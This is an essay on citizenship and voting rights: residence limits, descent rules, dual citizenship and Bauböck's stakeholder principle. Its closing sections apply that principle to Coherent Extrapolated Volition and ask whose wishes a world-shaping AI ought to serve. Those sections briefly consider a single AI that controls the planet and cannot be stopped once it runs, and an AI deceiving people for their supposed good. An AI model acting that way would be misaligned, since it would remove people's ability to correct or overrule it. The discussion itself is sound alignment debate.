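Harry Shindler, a British veteran of the Second World War, moved to Italy in 1982. He lost his vote under a British law that took it away from citizens after fifteen years abroad. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he still followed British politics closely and had kept strong ties to the country. In *Shindler v United Kingdom* (2013), the Court ruled unanimously against him. It held that Britain could confine the vote to citizens with a close connection to the country and that fifteen years was a generous period. Britain did not have to examine each emigrant's ties, and Shindler could regain the vote by moving back. Parliament later abolished the limit with effect from January 2024, after Shindler had died in February 2023 at the age of 101.

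In *Frank v Canada* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled by five votes to two that a five-year limit on voting from abroad violated the constitutional right of every citizen to vote. Two Canadians working at American universities had challenged the limit. The government defended it as fair to residents but did not show how emigrants' votes harmed them. Parliament had repealed the limit a few weeks before the ruling.

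Like the Canadian court, most courts have sided with voters abroad. Burton finds at least fifteen that have considered the question, and only the European Court and the Supreme Court of Uruguay (in 2020) ruled the other way. Most national constitutions give citizens the vote without mentioning residence, and the other courts' judges reason that people abroad are still citizens. These judges also distrust politicians who choose their own voters. The European Court, by contrast, was applying a treaty that requires states to hold free elections but leaves them considerable freedom over the details.

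Katharina can vote because of one of these rulings. In 1989, Austria's Constitutional Court abolished the residence requirement for national elections because the constitution has parliament elected by the "federal people", which the judges took to mean all citizens. The only difficulty they considered was where to register people abroad, and they suggested a voter's last residence, her birthplace or even her parents' birthplace. They did not ask whether someone who had never lived in Austria should have the same vote as a resident.

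Burton thinks that judges are right to be suspicious but shouldn't treat every citizen's right to vote as absolute. Every country denies the vote to at least its young children. If every citizen must have a vote, a government can also gain supportive voters by granting citizenship to people abroad, as Hungary's critics accuse it of doing. She would allow limits based on a stake in the country, as long as the people excluded have a way to show that they belong.

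Germany requires citizens who live abroad to have a connection to the country before they can vote. Its law used to let them vote if they had once lived in Germany for three months, even as babies, but excluded those who had always lived just across the border and commuted to work in Germany every day. The Constitutional Court struck this rule down in 2012 in a case brought by two German citizens who had grown up in Belgium. Citizens abroad can now vote if they have lived in Germany for at least three months after turning fourteen and within the past twenty-five years, or if they show that they know German politics at first hand and are affected by it.

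This second route would suit Lena, but it brings back the official discretion that Bauböck prefers to avoid. The danger of bias is smaller if the law names the kinds of proof that count, such as a job across the border, and smaller still if applicants can appeal to a court.

Judges may come to give more weight to the number of voters abroad. In the Canadian case, one judge in the majority relied on low participation and indicated that higher numbers could change the balance. After the limit ended, registrations from abroad rose from 15,603 to 55,512 at the 2019 election. Of those registered, 34,144 voted, out of about 18 million Canadians who voted in total.

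### New limits on descent in Italy and Canada

Italy used to pass citizenship down without any limit on generations. A man in Buenos Aires whose great-grandfather had left Genoa in 1900 could claim recognition as an Italian citizen if nobody in the line had lost citizenship before passing it on. He could then vote in Italian elections without ever having lived in the country.

A government decree of 28 March 2025 restricted Italian citizenship by descent, and parliament confirmed the change with amendments in May. People born abroad who hold another citizenship now count as never having acquired Italian citizenship unless they meet one of several conditions. For example, they qualify if a parent or grandparent holds, or held at death, only Italian citizenship, or if a parent lived in Italy for at least two continuous years after becoming a citizen and before the child's birth. The old rules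 still cover people who had applied for recognition, or had received an appointment to do so, by 27 March 2025. Parents who have been citizens since birth can also obtain citizenship for a young child by declaration within a fixed period.

The condition about a parent's residence fits the stakeholder principle well. It resembles the rule under which Nina could become Austrian if Lena had first lived in Austria. The condition about holding only Italian citizenship fits much less well. Suppose two brothers left Genoa for New York and only one became an American. His grandchildren cannot be Italian, but his brother's can, although all of them grew up on the same street and know equally little about Italy.

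Applying the limit to people already alive was also harsh. Under the old law they had been citizens from birth, even if no official had yet recognized it, and the deadline had passed by the time they heard of it. Bauböck says a state may abolish voting rights for later generations with less concern where few people have used them, because few will have come to rely on them. By the same reasoning, the loss is less serious for someone who had never thought of claiming Italian citizenship. But that reasoning does not justify applying the limit to a family that had spent two years collecting certificates. Italy could have given people a year to register and applied the new limit to later births.

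Italy's Constitutional Court has left these choices to parliament. In July 2025 it refused to strike down the old rule, which several lower courts had questioned because it included people with no real connection to the country. In March 2026 it rejected a Turin court's challenge to the new limits.

Canada moved in the other direction. In 2009 it had limited citizenship by descent to the first generation born abroad, no matter where they later lived. A woman born in Paris to Canadian parents and raised in Toronto from the age of two could not pass her citizenship to a child born while she was working in London. In December 2023 the Ontario Superior Court held the limit unconstitutional, and the government did not appeal.

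The new law took effect on 15 December 2025. A child born abroad on or after that date to a Canadian who was also born abroad is a citizen if the parent had a "substantial connection" to Canada, which means having spent at least 1,095 days (three years) there before the child's birth. The days do not have to be consecutive. The woman from Toronto easily qualifies, but someone who has only visited Canada on holiday does not.

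Canada's test is very close to what the stakeholder principle recommends, and in one respect it is better than Italy's residence condition. A parent who spent many school terms and summers in Canada may have a real connection to the country even if they never lived there for two continuous years. A weakness of Canada's test is that it counts the first three years of a parent's life as much as three years at university. A legislature that wanted a more accurate measure could discount early childhood, as Germany now does for voting rights.

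Canada did not apply the test to people born before the law took effect. Many of them became citizens automatically, including some whose families had left several generations earlier. A woman born in Ohio in 1990 to a family that left Nova Scotia a century ago may therefore be Canadian, while her cousin's baby born in 2026 is not. The stakeholder principle gives the woman no claim to citizenship. But she cannot vote in Canadian elections from Ohio, because Canada lets citizens vote from abroad only if they have lived in the country.

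## People with a stake in more than one country

Katharina could already have become an Italian citizen, because Italy lets citizens of other EU countries apply after four years' residence. She has not applied because Austria would normally withdraw her Austrian citizenship if she became Italian. The same rule kept Bauböck from naturalizing during eleven years in Italy, as he recounts in *Multiple citizenship is both inevitable and legitimate*. He continued to vote in Austria, where he had a house and planned to retire.

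Under the stakeholder principle, neither of them would have to choose, because a person's life can depend on more than one polity. Katharina's job and Lena's school depend on Italian politics, while Katharina's parents' pensions and her own chance of moving back depend on Austrian politics. The principle also limits how many citizenships Katharina could claim, because few people grow up or settle in more than two or three countries.

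Overlapping membership does not stop either country from governing itself. Bauböck accepts a polity's claim to self-government only if it is compatible with the equally legitimate claims of other polities, a condition he calls compossibility. Claims to territory often fail this test, because two states cannot both have full control of Graz. Claims to members usually pass, since Austria could keep Katharina as a citizen even if Italy made her one too.

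Many people have two citizenships from birth. A child with an Austrian mother and an Italian father inherits both, and a child born to foreigners in a country with ius soli may get one from her parents and another from her birthplace. To prevent this, states would have to take a citizenship away from the child or go back to letting only fathers pass theirs on.

### Three objections to voting in two countries

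Suppose Austria changed its law and Katharina became Italian as well. She could vote for both parliaments, while her neighbour Giulia, who has always lived in Florence, could vote for only one. Bauböck argues that this would not break the rule of one person, one vote, because the rule applies to each election separately. Katharina's vote would count once in Italy, like Giulia's, and once in Austria.

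Giulia might still think Katharina had an unfair privilege. Bauböck answers that a vote is a share in controlling a government whose decisions affect the future of all its citizens, not an asset that people can accumulate like money. Swiss citizens vote in elections and referendums at the local, cantonal and federal levels, but this does not make them better off than people elsewhere.

The Swiss comparison is imperfect because all Swiss citizens can vote at all three levels, whereas Giulia and Katharina have different numbers of votes. The difference is fair only because Giulia's life does not depend on Austria. Bauböck's reply therefore works for people with a real stake in both countries, but not for a man in Buenos Aires who votes in Italy because his great-grandfather was born there.

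Two American legal scholars objected to double voting on grounds of loyalty. Alexander Aleinikoff suggested in 1999 that states should sign treaties to prevent it, and David Martin proposed in 2003 that dual citizens should vote only where they live. Spiro answered that they assumed loyalty was a fixed quantity, so that attachment to one country must reduce attachment to the other. Bauböck agrees with Spiro, though he expects states to demand undivided loyalty during serious international conflicts. He also asks whether the United States would accept such a ban as a universal rule. It would stop Mexican-Americans from voting in Mexico, but it would also stop Americans who had become citizens of European countries from voting in the United States.

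Martin's rule also penalizes naturalization. A Mexican living in Chicago could keep voting in Mexico as a foreigner in the United States, but would lose that vote if she became an American citizen. When Bauböck wrote in 2007, the Philippines denied the vote from abroad to dual citizens and even to emigrants who had only applied for another citizenship. A state that doubts whether emigrants still have a stake should limit the vote for everyone who has been away for a long time, whatever citizenships they hold.

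Two countries can make incompatible demands on the same person, most obviously when both require military service. In 1963, European states adopted a convention that tried to avoid this by reducing dual nationality. Under a 1997 convention, dual nationals instead serve in only one country, normally the one where they live.

### One person counted twice in the European Union

Bauböck's reply about one person, one vote fails when the two countries elect representatives to a common body. Someone who could vote in both Texas and Pennsylvania would help elect two delegations to the same Congress. Federations therefore generally let people vote in only one of their member states. Bauböck thought that the EU might eventually face this problem, and Láncos (2014) raises a similar concern about EU countries that naturalize each other's citizens.

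EU law forbids anyone to vote twice in the same European Parliament election. No such rule covers national elections, although they determine which governments send ministers to the Council of the EU, which has to approve most EU laws.

In Crooked Timber's *One woman, two votes* (2013), a Belgian living in the Netherlands explains why she became Dutch. She worked and paid taxes there, her children were growing up there, and she wanted a vote. She had waited until she could keep her Belgian citizenship, because giving it up would have felt like denying part of herself. If she votes in both countries, she helps choose two of the governments that decide on an EU law, while a neighbour who is only Dutch helps choose one. The main voting rule in the Council of the EU also takes account of population, but it counts people where they live, so she is counted only in the Netherlands.

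One such voter will hardly ever matter, but a larger group could change a joint decision. Suppose two member states must both approve a law and each government follows the majority of its voters. Each country has 900,000 voters who are citizens of that country alone, of whom 425,000 support the law and 475,000 oppose it. Another 80,000 people are citizens of both countries, and all support it.

| | For | Against |
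|---|---:|---:|
| Country A, including all dual citizens | 505,000 | 475,000 |
| Country B, including all dual citizens | 505,000 | 475,000 |
| Both countries, counting each person once | 930,000 | 950,000 |

Both governments approve the law, although most of the voters oppose it. If the dual citizens voted only where they lived, with 40,000 in each country, the law would lose by 475,000 to 465,000 in both.

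The EU could let dual citizens vote in only one member state's national elections. But national parliaments also decide on pensions, schools and courts, so the Belgian-Dutch voter would lose her say over these in one country to correct her influence on the Council. At present, this loss would outweigh the benefit, because few people hold two EU nationalities. *Citizenship 2.0*, by the sociologist Yossi Harpaz, reports that 96 per cent of citizens of the Western and EU states he studied hold only one citizenship, and some of the others have a second one from outside the Union. The case for a limit would become stronger if more people held two EU nationalities and the Union took over more decisions from its members.

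### Equal power over the world

Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, object to double voting even where the two countries share no parliament or council. They argue that democratic equality requires everyone to have equal power over the world through voting. They ask why dual citizens may vote in two places if it is wrong to vote twice in the same election, and they reject several possible excuses.

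Futility Closet's *Ballot Measures* (2015) describes an example from Goodin and Tanasoca in which a Texan living in Pennsylvania can vote in both states but a native Pennsylvanian can vote in only one. Goodin and Tanasoca think a law allowing this might be legal but would be unfair. They suggest that one way to equalize power would be to let everyone vote in every election everywhere, though they concede that this is visionary.

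Their example does not show that voting in two independent countries is wrong. Texas and Pennsylvania belong to one federation, so Bauböck would also object to the Texan's second vote. The premise about equal power does apply to independent countries, but it gives no particular reason to object to dual citizens. An American with one citizenship has far more influence on the world than someone who can vote in both Iceland and Malta, and taking away one of the second person's votes would widen that gap. The premise is an objection to dividing the world into states of unequal power, and anyone who values self-government by separate countries has to accept some of that inequality.

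### Tanasoca's case for reform

Ana Tanasoca made a different argument in her 2018 book *The Ethics of Multiple Citizenship*. In its chapter *Multiple Citizenship and Collective Decision Making*, she holds that majority rule can express a coherent collective will only if voters share a frame of reference, such as a scale from left to right. Suppose three voters rank low, medium and high defence spending:

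| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Low | Medium | High |
| Ben | Medium | High | Low |
| Carla | High | Low | Medium |

A majority prefers low to medium, medium to high, and high to low, so no option beats both of the others. This happens because Carla likes both extremes better than the middle. If all three voters liked an option less the further it lay from their favourite, the majority's preferences could not form a cycle. Tanasoca doubts that dual citizens can reliably adapt their rankings to the frame voters use in each country, so their votes may make such cycles more likely.

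Bauböck replies that immigrants can bring a different outlook to elections whether or not they keep their old citizenship. In the *Review Symposium on Ana Tanasoca, The Ethics of Multiple Citizenship*, Tanasoca responds that she never claimed that dual citizenship creates competing frames, only that it lets people vote with them. She adds that no research has tested her hypothesis directly. Mantha-Hollands, another contributor to the symposium, cites studies that found little or no difference in political behaviour between dual citizens and other citizens.

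Bauböck's reply is persuasive. An immigrant does not acquire a new outlook by giving up her old citizenship, so banning dual citizenship would do little to restore a shared frame of reference. Tanasoca does not propose a ban, and she presents her argument as a modest one that other considerations may outweigh.

Bauböck also thought she wanted people to lose their old citizenship automatically when they naturalize, which she denies. She would prefer to let people hold several citizenships but require them to renew each one from time to time, so that membership depended on active choice. Bauböck fears that this would be a first step towards giving states more power to get rid of citizens. It could also harm people who simply forget to renew. Unlike an expired passport, which can be replaced, an expired citizenship may leave someone unable to go home when her mother falls ill.

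### Dual citizens in high office

The loyalty objection is stronger for people who hold high office. Suppose Katharina, now a citizen of both countries, became Italy's foreign minister and had to negotiate with Austria about border controls. If she made a concession, Italians could not easily tell whether it was a sensible bargain or a favour to her other country. Judges withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest, even if they would have decided fairly, but a foreign minister cannot withdraw from all dealings with a neighbouring state.

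Italy could therefore reasonably ask Katharina to give up her Austrian citizenship before taking office, or to suspend it if Austria allowed that. The requirement would not weaken her claim to citizenship and a vote in both countries, since she could avoid it by declining the post. Austria should let her regain her citizenship when she leaves office.

This reasoning applies to heads of government and to people in charge of foreign policy, defence or intelligence. It gives much less reason to exclude ordinary members of parliament, who share power with many colleagues. Yet Section 44 of the Australian constitution bars dual citizens from the federal parliament. Tanasoca finds it puzzling that the section also covers people who are merely entitled to another citizenship, perhaps without knowing it. In 2017 the High Court removed the deputy prime minister, Barnaby Joyce, from parliament because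 he had inherited New Zealand citizenship from his father. Joyce had already renounced it, and he won his seat back five weeks later.

The American rule that bars naturalized citizens from the presidency is even less suited to preventing conflicts of loyalty. It excludes people who gave up their other citizenship decades ago but admits dual citizens by birth. Bauböck traces the rule to a fear of foreign influence. Requiring presidents to renounce other citizenships would address that fear more directly. Such a requirement would need an exception for candidates who cannot renounce, because most Arab states and some Latin American ones do not allow renunciation.

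### Second passports as insurance

Many people acquire a second citizenship without meaning to live in the country that grants it. Harpaz, in *Books in Dialogue*, calls this compensatory citizenship because it makes up for what their first citizenship lacks, such as visa-free travel or security. *Citizenship 2.0*, GLOBALCIT's summary of his book, reports that more than three million people in Latin America and Eastern Europe have obtained a second citizenship from an EU country or the United States. Demand depends heavily on the passport people already have. Argentineans of Italian origin are almost thirty times more likely to apply for an Italian passport than Americans of Italian origin.

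Harpaz studied three groups in detail. Well-off Mexican families travelled to the United States to give birth so that their children would be American citizens. Israelis applied for citizenship of the European countries their families had come from, and often described this as recovering something their grandparents had unjustly lost. In Serbia, thousands of ethnic Serbs studied Hungarian to qualify for Hungarian citizenship, mainly to get jobs in Germany or Austria. Some Serbian applicants instead obtained it by fraud, and avoided using their new passports in Hungary for fear of being caught.

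In *Investors and ancestors*, Bauböck stresses that many of these people stay where they are. They value the second passport as a mark of status and as insurance against a future crisis.

The stakeholder principle gives most of them no claim because they lack a stake in the country, not because of their motives. Nadia, the bus driver, also wanted a passport for travelling, but she had a clear claim. Spiro mentions immigrants who naturalize only when they decide to retire to their country of origin, so that they can still come back. They are just as strategic, but their long residence gives them a stake. A Serb who has learned Hungarian to work in Vienna has made more effort than many immigrants, but his life does not depend on Hungary's self-government.

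Bauböck draws a similar distinction in *Genuine links and useful passports* (2018). He argues that citizenship can properly be useful to people as well as part of their identity. Immigrants have a growing interest in holding two citizenships so they can move between two countries, which is compatible with requiring a genuine link. Demand from people in less developed countries and from wealthy elites could undermine that requirement and eventually turn citizenship into a global market, but he saw little evidence that this would happen soon.

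An Italian passport could protect an Argentinean in a crisis and would burden Italy very little, so denying her one might seem harsh. But her neighbour without an Italian ancestor may need protection just as much. Citizenship by distant descent protects only people with the right ancestry, and in Mexico the similar protection of US citizenship goes mainly to families who can pay for a birth in the United States. The privileged are not always the ones who benefit, since Hungarian passports improved the position of Serbia's relatively poor Hungarian minority. A country that wants to help people in such places can offer them visas or residence permits, which would not depend on ancestry or give them a vote in a country where they have no stake.

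Some of the Israeli applicants have a different kind of claim. If a state stripped their grandparents of citizenship as part of persecuting them, it may owe the family restitution even if the grandchildren have no present stake in the country. This claim doesn't rest on the stakeholder principle but is compatible with it.

Tanasoca worries that better-off people can acquire second citizenships more easily. She would change tax treaties to give the poorer country the stronger claim when both of a dual citizen's countries could tax the same income. Bauböck warns that a ban on dual citizenship would hurt poor migrants more than the rich. The very rich can usually get visas anyway, but a cleaner from a poor country may need both passports to work in one country and care for her parents in the other.

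### Changes in the law

In 1990 only a quarter of the countries in Europe and the Americas let people keep their old citizenship when they naturalized. By 2016 more than 80 per cent did, according to Harpaz, who had data on 72 countries for 1990 and 88 for 2016. He writes in *The Rise of Dual Citizenship* that many Asian countries now allow dual citizenship too. China still does not, and Latvia accepts it only with certain countries, including EU and NATO members. Dual citizens make up more than a tenth of the population in Switzerland, Bosnia and Israel.

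In June 2024, Germany joined the majority of countries in generally allowing dual citizenship. Until then, most immigrants from outside the EU had to give up their old citizenship to become German, and Germans who naturalized outside the EU or Switzerland usually lost theirs unless they had obtained permission to keep it. The reform removed both rules. A Turkish worker who has spent thirty years in Cologne can now become a German citizen and vote there without giving up his citizenship in Turkey, where his parents live.

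Some governments, however, have tightened their rules on dual citizenship because of security fears. In an article published by Henley & Partners, a firm that advises buyers of second passports, Harpaz reports that Russia has tightened its restrictions on dual citizenship and that Ukraine bans dual citizenship with Russia. Finland has made it easier to strip dual citizens of their Finnish citizenship for crimes of disloyalty. Most democracies avoid making people stateless, so such laws generally don't apply to people with only one citizenship, which leaves dual citizens with a less secure status than their fellow citizens.

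In December 2025 Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced a bill to ban dual citizenship in the United States. Existing dual citizens would have a year to give up one of their citizenships, and the government would treat those who did nothing as having given up the American one.

Moreno's bill would probably conflict with a 1967 Supreme Court ruling. The State Department had refused to renew the passport of Beys Afroyim, a naturalized American born in Poland, because it said he had lost his citizenship by voting in an Israeli election. The Court ruled in his favour by five votes to four, holding that Congress cannot take away a person's citizenship unless he voluntarily gives it up. The bill would treat a failure to respond as consent, so a woman who grew up in Ohio and later became an Italian citizen could lose her American citizenship by missing a deadline.

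## Could a stake in the future decide whose values a world-shaping AI serves?

Under the stakeholder principle, Katharina can belong to Austria, Italy or both, because her life depends on how each country governs itself. Some writers on artificial intelligence have asked a similar question about everyone, namely whose wishes an AI should carry out if it became powerful enough to shape the future of every country.

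*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought better. Nobody has yet built such an AI, and researchers still debate the proposal, known as CEV. The individuals whose idealized wishes the AI would work out and serve are its extrapolation base. Yudkowsky includes every living human in this base.

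### What the AI would work out

Extrapolating someone's wishes means predicting what she would want under better conditions. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for that one if he knew where the diamond was.

Besides correcting factual mistakes, the AI would estimate what Fred would want after thinking longer and becoming more like the person he wishes he were. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. If Fred's real motive is hatred, and he believes nobody should kill out of hatred, the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition. Because nobody forms values alone, the AI would also model how people would influence one another as they learned and argued together.

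The AI would then look for wishes that these idealized people share. Yudkowsky suggested that strength of feeling should count as well as numbers, so a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. He also suggested that the AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he was unsure whether to build these rules in from the start. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example. If nearly everyone would object to being destroyed by a rogue AI but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and do nothing about the toppings.

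The procedure could also replace itself, if people's idealized wishes were for a constitution or a different kind of AI, or shut down, if they were for no AI at all. Arbital recommends CEV only for a later system, once people have learned to give an AI complicated goals reliably.

Some researchers doubt that humanity wants anything coherent. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that it is not useful to imagine a hidden goal that an AI must help humanity discover. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that any values all humans share, such as fairness, would be too abstract to guide an AI. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent, and thought the AI should then stop without acting. But even looking only for a shared wish to survive would require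 deciding whose wishes to examine.

### Why start with every living human?

Yudkowsky's first reason is fairness. Programmers do not deserve a larger say over the future than anyone else just because they build the AI.

A narrower base would also give the people outside it a reason to fight. If an American company built an AI to serve only Americans, everyone else would have good reason to sabotage it or race to build their own. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building such an AI. He would refuse to follow the Qur'an, so they would tell him to distrust his present opinions and include the whole world, expecting that people who knew more would turn to Islam. He could give them the same advice while expecting a different result. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tells a similar story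 about a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist.

The two sides in the al-Qaeda story only need to agree on the procedure, although *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* takes the story to mean that they discover they share one extrapolated volition. Each side may accept the procedure because it expects to win. Their agreement is fragile because whichever side first learned that it had lost would want to withdraw.

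Yudkowsky also wanted mistakes to be correctable. If the base ought to include chimpanzees, humanity's idealized wishes could add them later. Arbital says the same about the dead, and argues that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without bargaining. A commenter on the page objects that other people could just as well propose equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weight in proportion to present influence. Equal weight for the living would also take from researchers, investors and regulators most of the influence they now have, which might give them a reason to resist.

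The commenter seems right that the aim of avoiding conflict does not lead to equality. An equal split would give a president who commands an army one share in more than eight billion. If peace were the only aim, the president should get extra weight, and a community in the Amazon that has never heard of AI could get none, because it could not fight over the base. Peace and equality are separate values on Valentini's list. Arbital likewise relies on decency to explain why the base should include powerless people, and adds that they will be present in the future that the AI shapes, which is very close to the stakeholder principle.

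### Everyone has a stake

Suppose that a single AI can reshape the economy, the climate and the balance of military power everywhere, and that nobody can move out of its reach. Under the stakeholder test, anyone whose autonomy and well-being depend on this AI over the long term has a stake in it. Katharina's job and pension depend on it, as does the safety of Amadou's parents in Dakar. The Amazonians depend on it because it could clear or protect their forest. An ordinary state needs evidence of a stake, such as residence or upbringing, but for this AI being alive is enough.

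Recent work on AI draws a similar boundary using the all-affected principle. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* defines stakeholders as those whom AI systems affect directly or indirectly. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should have a say in AI because it influences who gets loans and university places and what political content people see. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine proposals that everyone affected by an AI should decide what constraints it must follow. This sense of "stakeholder" is broader than Bauböck's, which covers only people with a claim to membership. If an AI's reach is global, both senses cover the same people.

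The stakeholder principle gives a better reason for including some of them. A stake depends on the facts of a person's life, so the Amazonians have a claim whether or not they can protest or have relatives who might take offence. Someone who hates the AI, or whose opinions horrify everyone else, has the same claim as an enthusiast, just as Nadia's claim to citizenship did not depend on loving the country. The dead have no such claim because their lives can no longer go well or badly.

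The principle also counts against a safeguard that Arbital proposes for the AI's builders, in case most people turn out to be cruel. The AI would work out everyone's idealized wishes, then separately work out those of the project's contributors, weighted by contribution. The contributors could veto the first result but not amend it. If they did, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's idealized wishes that, given unchecked power, would disregard others. If the contributors vetoed that result too, the AI would shut down.

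Bauböck's objections to rewarding emigrants' remittances with votes apply here too. Contributions to an AI project are voluntary and very unequal, and a cleaner in Manila has as much at stake as an investor in California. A veto is less objectionable than extra votes, since it can only stop the AI. It also addresses a real danger, because a jury chosen from all of humanity would be no help if most of humanity were cruel. But fixed rights would protect people from that majority without giving the builders a special status.

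A base of people alive on one day fits the principle less well. A baby born the next morning would be outside it, though she might live under the AI for longer than anyone inside. States avoid this problem by admitting new citizens at birth. Bauböck considers this essential because he sees a political community as a society that governs itself across generations. An AI that followed his principle would have to add people as they were born and avoid irreversible decisions that left them nothing to influence.

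### Dependence on a ruler

For Bauböck, however, a stake has to be in a community's self-government, so not every kind of dependence counts, as his example of Iraqis and American elections showed. An AI is not a community, and people would depend on its decisions much as Iraqis depended on the American government's.

The argument for the base is also circular. The base is meant to make the AI's power legitimate by having the AI act on the wishes of the people it rules. But these eight billion people form a single group for this purpose only because the AI will rule them all. Bauböck makes the same objection to theories that define a people as everyone subject to a government, since the government then creates the people meant to authorize it.

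Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that the programmers would have to make it. His answer is that humanity's idealized wishes could change the procedure later. But the people whose wishes counted first would then decide whose counted next, just as existing voters decide a referendum on who can vote. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 per cent of idealized humanity were selfish, they might exclude the other 20 per cent. He refuses to have the programmers prevent this in advance because they would then be imposing their own values.

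New states face a similar circle. An earlier power usually drew their borders, and Bauböck would make the residents citizens. The circle matters less there because the citizens can later remove their government. People under the AI might have no such power. Yudkowsky considered letting one trusted person, the "Last Judge", inspect the expected result and stop the AI before it started. Once it was running, only humanity's idealized wishes could stop it, not actual people.

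Being among the people whose values the AI serves might not be enough, just as French citizenship would not have been enough for Algerians. People living under an all-powerful AI might have a claim to be free of it, and including their wishes in its calculations would not satisfy that claim.

### One AI and many polities

Bauböck's theory also assumes that there will always be many polities. He quotes the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who wrote that one sovereign world state "would be the end of all citizenship". He also argues that governments have more reason to listen to people who can leave. Katharina could move if Italy ignored her, but she could not escape an AI that controlled the whole planet. Compossibility would also have little use, because there would be no other power of the same kind whose claims the AI had to respect.

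An AI following CEV would not necessarily abolish countries. Yudkowsky hoped it would choose a few background rules that everyone could learn, and not manage the details of people's lives. If Austrians and Italians still wanted different pension systems after thinking it over, the AI would have no shared wish to act on and could leave the matter to their parliaments. It might do little more than prevent wars and plagues.

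Bauböck does not object to a global legal order that binds every state, but he rejects the idea of a global people that merely delegates powers to smaller ones. The AI's light supervision could come close to such delegation, because Austria's parliament would govern only as long as the AI, based on its reading of humanity's wishes, allowed it to. Austria would still govern itself if it could refuse that supervision, but not otherwise.

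Other proposals avoid this problem by not giving one AI so much power. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for a messy collection of actors with many different goals, and does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgment and public participation with safeguards against an AI monopoly. Both proposals suit Bauböck's theory much better than CEV does.

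A defender of the all-human base could reply that the AI, by binding all of humanity, would turn it into a single community of fate. People who cannot escape a common future all have an interest in how it goes, so everyone would seem to have the same kind of stake. Honohan's idea of future interdependence supports this reply, and so does Bauböck's own case for Union citizenship.

This reply shows that humanity could become a people, but a shared fate alone would not make it one. Passengers on a ferry share a fate in a storm without governing the ferry. Climate change already connects everyone's prospects, yet Bauböck observes that particular states put it on the international agenda, not a global people. Humanity would become a self-governing polity only if people could decide together what the AI should do and overrule it when they disagreed.

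If people built those institutions first, the stakeholder principle would give every human a claim to take part in them. The AI would then serve a people that already governed itself, so the argument would no longer be circular. Bauböck could still object that nobody could leave.

### Being in the base does not guarantee protection

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* asks what an ordinary man called Steve would gain from being one of the billions of people whose wishes guide an AI. Suppose that 51 per cent of people would mildly prefer the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. An AI that always chose the option that could beat every other in a majority vote would do so. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that cared so little, but having an all-powerful AI on its side would remove that risk. Steve could therefore be a victim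 of the AI even though his wishes helped to guide it.

Minorities could have more protection if the AI modelled a negotiation between representatives of everyone in the base. In one version of CEV, they would bargain as if the AI would pick one person at random and carry out that person's wishes should the talks fail. But suppose that 1 per cent of people want to torment everyone else, while the other 99 per cent would choose a good future for all. If a good future is worth 1 to each potential victim and torment is worth −100, the expected value of failed talks to each of them is:

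0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The 99 per cent would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to them than refusing it, so the cruel 1 per cent could demand almost everything. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepts this objection and credits it to Thomas Cederborg.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* concludes that Steve needs a meaningful influence over what the AI aims to do to him in particular, and that no AI guided by a group can give this to each person. The second claim may be too pessimistic, because a group's AI could operate under fixed rights. Democracies protect people through more than the vote. Under Bauböck's version of the all-subjected principle, people living under the AI would be entitled to equal protection and to ways to challenge its decisions.

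*Position* (2026) also calls for limits that idealized wishes cannot override. An AI would still have to be honest even if it concluded that idealized humanity would approve of some well-meant deception. Yudkowsky left a bill of rights out of his starting design because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. This is a good reason to keep the list short, but a right not to be tortured seems much less likely to be a mistake than a majority's permission to torture.

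### Predicted wishes in place of votes

The AI would predict the wishes of people in the base and act on those predictions, without the people doing anything themselves. Bauböck imagines an unelected ruler who considers everyone's interests and respects everyone's rights. He thinks such a ruler would treat adults like children, which would be degrading however wise the decisions were. CEV is open to much the same objection.

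Steingrüber and Baum explain why an actual say might matter. Nobody can prove which values an AI should have, so supporters of democratic approaches hope that its constraints can become legitimate if the people affected help choose them. Predicting what Katharina would choose after years of reflection does not give her a say now. Relying on the prediction may still produce better results than a vote, but that would be a different reason for using it.

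Yudkowsky agrees that people should not treat one another this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a superintelligence because carrying out an ill-informed request could be fatal. He also expects real votes to take over as people become wise enough that their decisions match their volitions. By Bauböck's standard, this reverses democracy, because the AI would judge when people were fit to vote, instead of citizens judging whether a government is fit to rule.

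### Infants and people with dementia

Idealization would remove one obstacle to including everybody. In a state, a newborn is a citizen but cannot vote because she does not understand politics. An AI that worked from idealized wishes would not require that understanding, so Katharina's granddaughter Nina could be in the base at six months old. The citizenry and the demos would then contain the same people.

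Bostrom suggested starting with living adults and using their idealized wishes to decide whether to include anyone else. He thought the doubtful cases were too few to affect the result much. That may be true of people in a permanent coma, but roughly three in ten humans are under eighteen, and under the stakeholder principle they belong from birth.

Nina's idealized wishes are harder to determine. Yudkowsky points out that an infant's mind does not contain a wish to become an adult, so an AI that extrapolated only her present mind might have her develop into something other than an adult. If it instead predicted the adult she would become, it would have to assume a particular upbringing, and she might want different things if she were raised in Florence rather than Graz. For someone with Alzheimer's disease, the AI would have to choose between the person's present mind and the one they had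 ten years ago.

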